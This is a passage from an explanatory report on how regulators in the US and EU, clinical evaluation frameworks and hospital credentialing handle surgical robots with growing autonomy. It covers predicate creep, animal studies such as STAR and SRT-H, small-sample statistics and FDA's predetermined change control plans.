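Lee and colleagues discuss two remedies for predicate creep. The FDA could use autonomy levels to define more precisely what a manufacturer must prove for its robot to count as equivalent to a predicate. Or it could treat future Level 4 and 5 robots as Class III devices, which would need premarket approval (PMA) and so could not rely on a predicate.

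The main objection to requiring premarket approval (PMA) is that it often takes much more time and money than clearance of a Class II device. PMA is also rare. Shapiro estimated that only about 2% of devices needing review reached the market through PMA or a related exemption, though his figure is now old. Lee and colleagues worry that the expense would keep newer and smaller companies out of a field where a few large ones already drive most of the progress. Specialties with small markets might fall further behind.

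The worry is reasonable, but the extra burden may be smaller than it looks, because a company that wants to remove the surgeon's supervision should be running clinical trials anyway. Monogram, for example, started one for its more autonomous robot. The burden would be hardest to justify for a robot that could do little damage, such as one that transplants hair.

A better dividing line might be whether the robot has to be safe even if the surgeon misses an error. If so, its maker has to prove that the robot is safe without counting on the surgeon to catch mistakes. Makers of earlier robots did not have to prove this, and evidence about those robots is of little help. Under its existing rules, FDA could find that such a robot raises different questions of safety, which would put it in Class III. Agler told developers that this was possible, saying a Class II device "may require PMA" once they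 add autonomy.

Even then, PMA would not be certain, because the maker could ask for De Novo classification instead. Special controls could include clinical testing, so a strict De Novo decision might achieve much of what supporters of PMA want. But the robot would then become a predicate, and the next company could start a new chain from it.

In a white paper on AI regulation, SAGES (2025), a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argues that regulators designed the device classes for products whose functions stay fixed, not for hybrids of hardware and software that include AI. Premarket approval (PMA) would not solve this problem, because it also starts with a judgement about one version of a product.

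### Where the device ends and medical practice begins

FDA does not regulate medical practice because the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars it from interfering with a doctor's decision to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition. States license and can discipline doctors, while professional societies set many of the standards for training and care.

This division assumes that a person makes the medical decisions. Lee and colleagues report a concern that robots at Levels 4 and 5 might be practising medicine, which is more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA. They want the societies, regulators and engineers to work out together how to evaluate such robots.

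The machine itself would almost certainly remain a device. Agler's examples of autonomous devices include insulin pumps that adjust the dose and heart implants that detect and correct an abnormal rhythm. Both make treatment decisions from minute to minute, and FDA regulates both. The rules on software that advises clinicians support the same conclusion. Agler explains that such software can fall outside FDA's control only if it meets four conditions, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. FDA therefore has a stronger claim to regulate a system when a doctor is less able to check it.

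However, an insulin pump adjusts a treatment that a doctor has already prescribed. If a Level 5 robot decided whether a patient should have an operation, it would be doing something states normally license a person to do. FDA could judge how often the robot chose correctly, but its approval would not settle whether a state allowed surgery with no licensed surgeon in charge, or who would be responsible for a bad decision. The robot would need permission from both FDA and the state, and state licensing boards have little experience of examining machines.

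### Surgical robots with AI in Europe

European law comes closer to treating autonomy as a reason for stricter control. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. A device's class depends partly on how far it enters the body, how long it stays there and whether it delivers energy in a dangerous way. One rule puts a treatment device in Class III if its built-in diagnostic function largely determines how it manages the patient. The regulation's examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators.

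This rule probably would not cover a robot that follows a surgeon's fixed plan, but it might cover one that examines tissue during an operation and decides what to remove. That would depend largely on whether regulators regarded recognising the tissue as diagnosis. The rule is narrower than an autonomy scale but, unlike any US device class, it depends on who or what makes the decision.

The regulation also makes chains of equivalence harder to build. Every maker must carry out a clinical evaluation, which may draw on published research or on data about an equivalent device. The maker of a Class III device normally has to run its own clinical investigation as well. To rely on a competitor's device instead, it needs a contract giving it full access to the competitor's technical documents. Monogram needed no such contract with Stryker to use the Mako as a predicate in the United States.

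The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, which includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs assessment by a notified body. A surgical robot that uses AI to plan or guide its cutting would normally count as high-risk. Its maker would have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep automatic logs and design the robot so that people can oversee it effectively. The oversight must suit the robot's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting where it is used. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias and stop it. One notified body can check these requirements together with those for medical devices.

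So the Act makes the surgeon's supervision a design requirement. A maker could meet it fairly easily for a bone mill with a stop button, but it would be much harder to meet for a Level 5 robot, which is designed to operate without a supervisor.

These duties do not yet apply to AI in products such as medical devices. They were due to begin in August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. Under the Act's transitional rules, a system already on the market before that date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. This gives makers a reason to launch before the deadline and keep later changes small.

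## How clinicians test and extend a robot's autonomy

Researchers who want a robot to do more of an operation by itself usually test it first on artificial tissue, then on dead tissue, live animals and finally people. The FDA cleared Monogram's knee robot based on tests with cadavers and synthetic knees. Surgeons already routinely use robots that cut bone or prostate tissue to a surgeon's plan. Most robots that sew or dissect soft tissue, and have to adjust as it moves, have not yet moved beyond animal testing.

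### Sewing intestine in pigs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) has one of the longest records. It performs anastomosis, sewing two ends of intestine together. Surgeons do this more than a million times a year in the United States, and uneven stitches make a leak more likely.

In 2016, STAR's developers reported that the robot had operated on four live pigs. They held the intestine still outside the body and put fluorescent markers on it so cameras could follow it. Software planned a line of stitches, and the robot placed them while a person supervised each step. *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible*, a statement from Children's National, the hospital that developed the robot, reports that all four pigs survived without complications. The fastest robotic operation took 35 minutes, compared with eight minutes by hand.

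The team's 2016 paper, *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery*, called the outcome superior to surgery by experts. The stitches were more even and the joins withstood higher pressure. But the robot placed only 57.8% of its stitches without a person adjusting its position. Peter Kim, a senior surgeon at the hospital, said at the time that some or all of the technology could reach patients within two years, with the right partner.

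Six years later the robot was still operating on pigs, but the task was harder. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022), the robot worked through small openings on intestine left inside the abdomen, where it moves with every breath. The robot waited for a pause in the breathing, scanned the tissue and proposed stitching plans, and the operator chose one. After each stitch the robot scanned again, and if the tissue had shifted by more than 3 mm, it prompted the operator to start a new plan.

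| | Artificial intestine | Live pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Operations by STAR | 5 | 4 |
| Stitches by STAR | 118 | 86 |
| Stitches placed correctly at the first attempt | 83% | 66% |
| Average time with STAR | 55 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Keyhole operations by hand, for comparison | 4 | 1 |
| Average time by hand | 51 minutes | 26 minutes |

On artificial intestine, STAR needed fewer corrections than the surgeons. It averaged 0.17 extra attempts per stitch, compared with 0.44 for surgeons using a da Vinci and 1.03 for surgeons using hand-held instruments. In the live pigs, its average doubled to 0.34. The surgeon in the live-pig comparison averaged 0.43 but operated on only one pig, which is too few for a useful comparison.

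The live operations were harder for STAR than the drop from 83% to 66% suggests, because it also had more human help with them. To protect the animals, the team had the operator fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch and approve each firing of the needle.

Saeidi and colleagues concluded that STAR could match expert surgeons in making joins that do not leak, but their results for individual pigs are less reassuring. A week after surgery, they tested each healed join by raising the pressure inside it, up to a limit of 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's join and two of the robot's four reached the limit, while the robot's other two failed at 0.23 and 0.12 pounds per square inch.

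### Eight gallbladders

STAR's engineers programmed most of its behaviour. A newer approach, imitation learning, trains a robot on recordings of people doing the task. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon closes two small tubes with clips and cuts between the clips.

The SRT-H system has two layers. The upper layer processes the camera images and outputs an instruction in plain language, either the next task or a correction such as moving the left gripper closer. The lower layer turns the instruction into movement. According to the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), the training data consisted of about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations, the demonstrator deliberately put the robot in a bad situation, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover.

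The team tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, and it completed the steps on all eight without human intervention. It made mistakes, and in one case the clip applier moved toward both tubes at once before the upper layer redirected it to one. Recovering from errors matters in a long operation because a robot that does each of 20 steps correctly 98% of the time and cannot recover will finish only about two operations in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

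However, the gallbladders were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. In one demonstration, the team used red dye to imitate blood, and the robot coped even though it had not trained on anything that looked similar. The dye changed what the camera saw, but the demonstration did not test whether the robot could stop bleeding before a patient lost too much blood.

### What eight successes prove

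A 100% success rate sounds conclusive, but a fairly unreliable robot can succeed eight times in a row by luck. Suppose the robot fails in a fraction *p* of operations and each operation is independent of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results, one sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

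*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For eight successes, this gives an upper limit of 31% at 95% confidence, though the true failure rate could be far lower. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all eight. For large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Operations in a row without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
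|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Researchers can make a small experiment look larger by counting parts of an operation instead of whole operations. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026), a robot removed tumours from eight artificial kidneys modelled on patients' scans. It made 77 cuts, and none went into the tumour. The upper limit on the failure rate is again 31% if we count kidneys, but 3.8% if we count cuts. However, each kidney took nearly ten cuts, and a 3.8% risk repeated that many times comes to 31% per kidney. Counting cuts therefore adds no assurance about the whole operation, even if the cuts are independent. They probably are not, since a robot that has misjudged where a tumour lies may make several bad cuts in the same kidney.

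*EndoRSI* (2026) tested a robot that steers a flexible instrument through pigs' windpipes. The team recorded 231 attempts across several versions of the robot and two human operators, but all in the same six windpipes. The study handles this problem well by treating the windpipes as the independent units and the repeated attempts in each as technical repetitions.

The kidney study also suggests how large a useful sample would be. Kilmer and colleagues cite a figure of 5.5% for how often human surgeons leave cancer at the edge of the removed tissue. To show with 95% confidence that a robot did no worse, a team would need 53 successes in a row. These would have to be in patients, because artificial kidneys cannot show how the robot handles bleeding. Supervision would help less than usual, since a surgeon often cannot see that a cut has entered the tumour, and the pathologist finds out only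 hours or days later.

### Live animals in 2026

The strongest recent experiment in live animals is an appendix removal in rabbits. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) fixed sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments to record a surgeon's movements. They trained the robot on 849 of these demonstrations from four live rabbits and tested it on four others.

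In each test the surgeon put the instruments in place, handed over control and pressed a key to tell the robot which of four phases it was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut, or cutting. The robot controlled both arms and an electrically heated cutting instrument. It could turn on the current only after passing five checks, including one that the instrument's jaws were closed. The surgeon could take over at any moment.

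The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, in 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, a safety system stopped it at the handover because one arm was in an awkward position, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals were alive and apparently healthy a week later. With one failure in four, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 75%. If the fourth rabbit is excluded because the learned software never got to act, the robot succeeded in all three remaining cases and the limit is 63%.

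The surgeon had to supply the phase because the robot's phase-recognition software was unreliable. It agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of the steps, about the same as random guessing among four phases. Yee and colleagues attribute this to a change in the camera images between training and use. As with STAR, a person took back part of the job when the robot operated on live tissue.

Two other findings from this work affect how such robots should be tested. Training first on dead rabbits made almost no difference once the robot had enough data from live ones, so success on dead tissue may be a poor guide to live surgery. The team also compared 31 designs in a simulator. As they retrained more of the vision software, its predictions came closer to the surgeon's recorded movements, but the share of simulated operations in which the robot strained dangerously against the entry point rose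 from 6% to 69% over the same series of designs. A regulator who accepted prediction error, a common laboratory measure, as evidence of safety would have preferred the most dangerous design in that series.

The Chinese company Shanghai MedBot has reported a more ambitious operation. According to *No Hands on Deck*, a blog post by the law firm Mewburn Ellis, the company's Toumai robot removed a pig's gallbladder, completing 88% of the steps at the first attempt and correcting itself on the others. If this is accurate, Toumai did much more of an operation than SRT-H did, and did it in an animal. But this is a secondhand report of a company's account of one experiment, and the company accepts that the robot needs further validation before use in people.

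Some robots in recent animal surgery have much less autonomy than their appearance suggests. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals in live pigs using human-shaped robots, but a senior surgeon controlled the operating robot from a console. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* presents an autonomous assistant as a later goal. Other teams automate less dangerous tasks. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot moved the camera by itself while surgeons removed kidneys from live pigs. Camera control is a sensible function to automate early because the surgeon notices at once when the camera is badly aimed, though bad aim can still delay an operation or hide a problem.

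AI has also been used in robots that operate on people. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* describes a Horizon Surgical system, used in a first human trial, in which AI identifies the tissues of the eye and helps guide the robot's arms. The AI assisted a surgeon, so it did much less than SRT-H did on gallbladders.

Reviews of the field agree that learned autonomy has not been used on patients. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) examined 220 studies published up to March 2026 and found no report of a robot trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, operating autonomously on a living person. Only seven studies had tested the same task in simulation and on a real robot. In those studies, the success rate on the real robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower.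 Fewer than 3% of the applied studies used explicit safety constraints, formal verification or tests designed to meet regulators' requirements.

### From the first patient to routine use

If the developers of STAR or SRT-H wanted to test their robots on people, they could follow the stages of the IDEAL framework, which are idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. A group of surgeons and researchers published the framework in *The Lancet* in 2009 because surgery had no equivalent to the phases of drug testing. A later version for devices added a Stage 0 for work before the first patient.

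| Stage | Patients | What researchers measure | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Preclinical | None; simulators, cadavers and animals | Whether the device works and how it fails | Enough evidence of safety to justify a first patient |
| 1. Idea | One or a few, carefully chosen | Whether the operation is possible; serious harm | Success without unacceptable harm |
| 2a. Development | Up to a few dozen, with few surgeons | Safety, technical success and every change to the method | The method has stopped changing |
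| 2b. Exploration | A larger group, with more surgeons | Short-term results and how quickly surgeons learn | Surgeons agree on the method and on which patients it suits, and a trial is feasible |
| 3. Assessment | Patients in a comparative trial, usually randomised | Results and costs against standard treatment | The results justify general use |
| 4. Long-term study | Everyone who has the procedure, through registries | Rare and late harms, and changes in use | Monitoring continues |

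The version for robots, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, divides this work into three periods. During development (roughly Stages 0 to 2a), researchers study both whether the robot works and how it affects the whole operating team, because the hardware and software are still changing. During comparative evaluation (Stages 2b and 3), they have to allow for learning curves. A surgeon's tenth operation with a new robot will probably go worse than the hundredth, so researchers who start a trial too early may reject a good machine. Long-term monitoring (Stage 4) depends on hospitals pooling their data.

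Soft-tissue robots have hardly begun this sequence. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery*, by Vasey, Lippert and colleagues, reviews 129 studies of AI for use during robotic operations, published between 2010 and May 2022. All were at Stage 0. Ninety per cent used computer simulations or artificial materials, and only four used live pigs. Three-quarters concerned Level 1 assistance, and two reached Level 3.

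IDEAL's stages track how well surgeons understand a procedure, but not how much of it a machine does. Suppose a robot like STAR reached Stage 4 with a surgeon approving every stitch, and its maker then removed that approval step. The stitches would be the same, but new patients would lack a protection that earlier patients had. It would be sensible to return to Stage 2a and operate on a few dozen patients with close monitoring, but the maker could argue that the procedure had not changed. Ethics committees and journals can also insist on IDEAL's recommendations, but these have no legal force of their own.

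Vasey also led the development of DECIDE-AI, a companion guideline from 2022. It lists 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones that researchers should report when they first test an AI decision-support system with real clinicians and patients. The items include who used the system and what training they had, how it fitted into their work, how often they departed from its advice, what errors occurred and whether anyone modified the system during the study.

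DECIDE-AI was designed for software that advises clinicians, so it fits autonomous robots imperfectly. Its count of how often people depart from the machine's advice is still the right kind of figure to report. In the STAR study, the 29 corrections in live pigs are much more informative than the completion of all four operations. But a reporting guideline sets no pass mark, so a team could comply with every item even if its robot performed very badly.

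Nobody has yet agreed on a pass mark. Wachs (2026), in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*, reports that clinicians, engineers and American research agencies meeting in December 2025 listed the lack of standardised evaluation methods as one of the field's critical gaps. They expected autonomy in medicine to arrive incrementally.

### How hospitals decide who may use a robot

Hospitals have used a form of graduated permission for surgeons for much longer. In the United States, a hospital first checks a surgeon's licence, training and record (credentialing), then grants permission to perform particular procedures there (privileges). Many hospitals require separate privileges for robotic surgery, even if the surgeon has done the same operation by hand for years.

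A surgeon who did not learn robotic surgery during residency typically goes through four steps:

1. Take a course on the machine, often run by its maker, and practise on a simulator until reaching a set score.
2. Watch or assist at operations by an experienced robotic surgeon.
3. Perform a few operations while a proctor, a surgeon with experience of the robot, observes and reports to the hospital.
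4. Receive privileges, which the hospital reviews periodically and can restrict or withdraw.

The number of supervised operations varies between hospitals and is often fewer than ten. This is very weak statistical evidence, since three operations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. Hospitals accept it because they already know a lot about the surgeon. Someone who has removed hundreds of prostates by hand knows the anatomy and what to do about bleeding, so the proctor only has to check whether they can also handle the robot.

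Even so, a few supervised cases can be too few to show how a surgeon will manage a difficult patient alone. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a urologist had completed two prostate removals with the da Vinci under a proctor before operating without one for the first time. That patient was obese, which made the operation harder, and suffered a tear in the rectum and other serious complications. The Washington Supreme Court held in 2017 that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon about the robot's dangers, because the hospital decides who may use it.

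### How trainees earn independence

A resident, a doctor training to be a surgeon, starts with less experience and gains independence over several years. Supervisors increasingly record this progress with entrustment ratings, which describe how much help a trainee needed or how much independence the supervisor allowed. A common one in American surgery is the Zwisch scale, named after the surgeon Joseph Zwischenberger. It has four levels:

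1. **Show and tell.** The supervisor performs the critical part of the operation and explains it.
2. **Active help.** The trainee does some of the work while the supervisor leads.
3. **Passive help.** The trainee leads, and the supervisor assists and corrects.
4. **Supervision only.** The trainee works without help, and the supervisor steps in only to keep the patient safe.

This resembles the autonomy scale for robots, except that a supervisor assigns the resident's level after a particular operation. The same resident might get a 4 for a hernia repair and a 2 for a bowel resection on the same day. But Lee and colleagues give a robot a single level, based on its most autonomous feature.

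George and colleagues tested the reliability of the Zwisch scale in a 2014 study in the *Journal of Surgical Education*. After some training, 27 supervisors made 1,490 ratings of 31 residents, and the ratings rose with years of training. The researchers also filmed eight operations and had two other people rate each one. Agreement between the three raters was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.98. This is a good result, but it comes from only eight operations, the same as the number of gallbladders SRT-H operated on.

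High agreement also does not show that the Zwisch scale measures skill. The scale records how much independence the supervisor gave, so an able resident can get a low rating from a nervous supervisor. Supervisors may also be unfair. In 2017, Meyerson and colleagues found that women training in chest surgery received less autonomy in the operating room than men did. In the terms used for AI agents, the scale measures permission, but training programmes use it as evidence of capability. They partly correct for this by collecting many ratings from different supervisors over several years.

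### Whether a machine can be treated like a trainee

It seems natural to extend a robot's autonomy the way supervisors extend a trainee's, because the medical profession already accepts that approach. A resident doesn't have to complete 299 perfect operations before working with less help. A supervisor watches for a while, hands over a little more of the work, and takes it back if things go badly.

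A supervisor who watches a resident do five operations learns about much more than those five. People who can sew intestine neatly in one patient can normally do so in the next, and supervisors know from their own training which variations are hard. Supervisors can also ask residents what they would do if an artery started bleeding. A resident who is lost will usually slow down or ask for help, and the supervisor recognises the signs.

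A robot's skills may not be linked in this way. Yee's robot could grasp, lift and cut a live rabbit's appendix, but when the camera images changed, it could no longer identify which of these steps to perform. A resident who could perform the operation would still know which step came next after a change of camera. Shahid and colleagues found the same weakness across the field, where most systems learn a single skill for one setup and generalise poorly to other procedures, instruments or anatomy.

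The usual measures of a surgeon's skill don't transfer to robots either. Nagy and Haidegger point out that researchers validate these measures against experience, such as years of practice or number of operations, which has no clear meaning for a robot. Smooth, economical movement is a sign of skill in a person, but a robot can move smoothly to the wrong place. In 2022, Nagy and Haidegger thought that comparing measures across a whole population of robots was the proper solution but impossible in practice. Yee's simulated comparison of 31 designs comes fairly close to this, and it supports their worry because the measure that looked natural was misleading.

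Human skill, however, transfers less well than the argument assumes, which is why experienced surgeons need a proctor when they move to a robot. More importantly, evidence about a machine can be pooled. If 30 hospitals each complete ten operations with the same robot and software, that makes 300 trials of one system, whereas ten operations by each of 30 residents are only ten trials of each person. Testers can also put a robot through the same simulated emergency a thousand times with small variations, which would be impractical with a resident. A robot does not tire over a long list of patients, and it can record everything it does.

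Identical robots also share their faults. A resident's dangerous habit endangers patients in one hospital, where a supervisor may correct it, but a software fault would be present in every copy of the robot. If the fault appears only with unusual anatomy, each hospital might see it once and blame bad luck. Pooling results across robots works only while the software stays the same, since an update may change behaviour that earlier operations tested.

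The medical model seems to be a better guide to procedure than to how many operations are enough. It makes sense to supervise a robot closely at first, allow it one function at a time and be ready to withdraw that permission. But three or four good operations are not enough for a robot, because they are persuasive only when the supervisor already understands the person performing them. A robot needs a much larger sample and, at first, a much narrower permission. For Yee's robot, that might mean one operation with one model of camera, with the surgeon still choosing each phase. Its developers should have to test it again before it uses a different camera, a requirement no hospital would place on a surgeon.

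## Approving software changes in advance

If a robot needs testing again before it uses a different camera, the ordinary rules usually require its maker to go back to FDA as well. The Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* that FDA generally requires a new 510(k), or a supplement to a PMA, when a maker needs to change a device already on the market.

This works well enough for a machine that changes every few years, but a maker can retrain AI software whenever it has collected more data. FDA took 238 days to clear Monogram's knee robot and two months to clear a new menu on the da Vinci 5. If a review took 238 days, a maker that retrained its software every three months would have two newer versions ready before FDA decided on the first. The maker might reasonably stop submitting updates and leave an older, less accurate version in hospitals.

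A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is meant to solve this problem. The maker lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test them, and submits the plan with the device. If FDA authorises both, the maker can make the listed changes later without another submission.

### What the law allows

The FDA proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. In December 2022, Congress gave it a legal basis by adding section 515C (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to every device, with or without AI.

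FDA can approve planned software changes in advance only if the device is safe and effective without them, so a maker cannot sell a robot that misjudges the edge of a bone on the promise of fixing the error later. A device cleared through 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. FDA may add other requirements, such as performance standards for the changes and notification if the device does not work as the plan intended.

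FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details for devices with AI software. FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the new version as having the same parts, decision steps and examples. FDA's companion document for devices of all kinds, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), is a draft. Plans are optional, and a maker can still submit each change separately.

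### What goes into a plan

A plan starts with a description of modifications. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. For each one, the maker gives the reason for it, how often updates will happen, whether a person or the software itself will install them, and whether every device will receive the same version. FDA considers three kinds of change generally suitable:

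- better measured performance after retraining on the same type of data;
- new sources of data, such as another make of scanner;
- some changes in use, such as better performance for a group of patients the device already covers.

All of them must stay within the device's intended use, and FDA thinks they should normally stay within its indications too.

The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change. It has four components:

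1. Data management. The maker explains where new data will come from, whether they represent the patients who will use the device, and how it will keep the test data away from the people developing the model.
2. Retraining. The maker identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, for example a certain amount of new data or a drift in the data over time.
3. Performance evaluation. The maker fixes the measures, the statistical tests and the pass marks before it has any results. If the software controls hardware, the maker also has to test how the hardware behaves after the change.
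4. Update procedures. The maker describes how it will install the new version, tell users, revise the labelling and watch for problems. FDA also asks whether there are criteria for returning devices to the previous version.

The last part is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients. The maker has to consider the changes together as well as separately, because two changes that are harmless on their own can interact badly. For example, a robot's software might work with a new scanner and also work after retraining, but the retrained version might fail on the new scanner's images.

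### Deciding on a single change

Once FDA has authorised a plan, the maker applies it by answering three questions about each change.

1. Is the change in the description of modifications? If not, the ordinary rules apply, and a significant change needs a new submission.
2. Did the maker follow the protocol? If not, it will probably need a new submission even though FDA agreed to the change itself.
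3. Did the new version meet the pass marks? If not, the maker records the failure and does not release that change.

If all three answers are yes, the manufacturer releases the update, revises the labelling and files the evidence in its quality system, the internal records and procedures that FDA requires.

FDA holds companies to the protocol. In one of its hypothetical cases, a company carries out its planned retraining of software that recommends ventilator settings, but it cannot use the reference standard it promised (the agreed method for establishing a patient's true condition) and substitutes another. The company needs a new submission, even if the retrained software is excellent.

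A maker may repeat a failed test if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan. A corrupted data file would presumably qualify, but disappointing accuracy would not. If the maker releases the change despite the failed test, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and FDA can seize it or go to court to stop its sale.

However, FDA does not see the results before an update reaches patients. The maker generates the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, judges it against the pass marks FDA approved in advance, and keeps it on file. Precise pass marks are therefore very important, because a vague one would let the maker decide after the fact what counted as good enough.

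### Fewer false alarms in intensive care

The FDA illustrates a precise pass mark with the example of a patient monitor. The software reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms, but a monitor that sounds less often could also miss real emergencies.

The plan therefore requires that the false-alarm rate fall significantly and that sensitivity, the share of real episodes the monitor detects, pass a non-inferiority test. Passing this test means showing that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a small, fixed margin.

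FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose the original monitor detects 90% of episodes and the plan allows a loss of at most 3 percentage points. The maker must then show that the new version's sensitivity is above 87%. In a test on 1,000 episodes, the new version detects 895, or 89.5%. Treating the original 90% as exactly known, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is:

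0.895 − 1.96 × √(0.895 × 0.105 / 1,000) ≈ 0.876

The lower end of the confidence interval is 87.6%, so the new version passes. If it had detected 179 of only 200 episodes, the estimate would still be 89.5%, but the lower end would drop to 85.3% and the version would fail. A maker that wants a small margin therefore needs a lot of data.

Suppose the maker also tests each version on 2,000 recordings of stable patients, and false alarms fall from 10% to 7%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 1.3 to 4.7 percentage points, which excludes zero. The update meets both conditions, so the maker can release it.

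The baseline matters as much as the margin. In FDA's example, the maker compares sensitivity with that of the original device. If it compared each update with the previous one, four updates could each lose 3 points, and sensitivity could fall from 90% to 78% without a failed test. With the original as baseline, every update has to beat 87%. FDA recommends testing against both the original and the latest version, which would also reveal a sudden drop from a recent improvement.

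This partly addresses predicate creep. Section 515C adds another safeguard by requiring a company that uses somebody else's device as a predicate to compare its own with the version FDA cleared before any changes were made under the plan. But once FDA clears an updated version through a later 510(k), that version can also be a predicate, and FDA does not intend to re-review changes the maker properly made under its plan. The chain of predicates can therefore continue, though with fewer links that nobody outside the company has examined.

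Allowing repeated attempts is another weakness. A version whose true sensitivity was exactly 87% would have about a 2.5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the maker tried 20 such versions in independent tests, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). If the maker reuses the same test data, developers also gradually learn which changes raise scores on those data. FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this, but leaves the method to them. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require fresh data after each failure.

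At least one company has carried out a change like this. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and FDA authorised it through De Novo with a plan for later changes. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in a single group, so that the software was not tested on people it had learned from, and checked that the updated version performed no worse than the previous one in any subgroup.

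### When the monitor learns something new

FDA then considers a case in which the maker retrains the monitor to improve its sensitivity, but sensitivity and false alarms do not change. Unexpectedly, the new version can predict instability before it begins, which the old one could not do. The maker wants to advertise this.

The monitor can now predict problems, but its maker needs a new submission before selling it for that purpose. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so meeting its pass marks doesn't show whether these predictions are accurate. Staff also have a different decision to make. A nurse who responds to the original alarm can look at the patient and see that something is wrong, but after an early warning the patient may still look well, and the nurse has to decide whether to treat someone based on the software's prediction alone.

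FDA's other hypothetical cases draw the line in similar places.

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on more phones with good enough cameras | A version that patients use themselves |
| X-ray software for feeding tubes | Detecting more misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
| Ultrasound assistant for the shoulder | Finding abnormalities more accurately | Claiming better results for one group of children |
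| Imaging system for cancer | Finding lesions faster without losing accuracy | Use in patients outside the intended population |

The ultrasound case is the strictest. The device's indications already covered children, and the maker only wanted to say that it now worked better for some of them, but the plan did not list that improvement. A change can fall outside the plan even if it is safe, useful and within the existing indications.

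The skin-lesion case is the most relevant to autonomy. The software would analyse lesions much as before, but patients would receive its advice directly instead of through a doctor. The FDA says this would introduce many risks that the plan did not address.

### A bone mill that no longer asks

The following example and its figures were invented for this report and do not come from FDA. A bone-milling robot has software that traces the edge of the bone on a CT scan and proposes a cutting plan. The surgeon reviews and approves the plan, and the robot then mills the bone under supervision.

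The maker obtains a PCCP for the image analysis. It may retrain the software on more scans and release the new version if the average error in tracing the bone falls from 0.8 mm to 0.6 mm or less and does not grow for patients with severe deformities or old metal implants. The test scans must come from hospitals that supplied no training data. Because the software guides a cutting tool, the maker must also mill a set of synthetic bones and measure the cuts. This looks like a good use of a PCCP because the change is specific, the maker can measure it, and the surgeon's job stays the same.

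After three updates, surgeons are altering only 2% of the cutting plans, and the maker now wants the robot to start milling without waiting for approval. The software's record is excellent, but the tests measured how well it traced bone, not whether the resulting plan suited the patient. In 20 of every 1,000 operations, the robot would carry out a plan that a surgeon would have changed.

FDA would probably not authorise a plan that let the maker stop requiring the surgeon's approval. If the plan did not list this change, the maker would need to file a new submission, because the change could significantly affect safety. If the plan did list it, FDA would have to decide, before anyone had evidence from patients, that the robot would remain safe, effective and equivalent to its predicate without the surgeon's approval.

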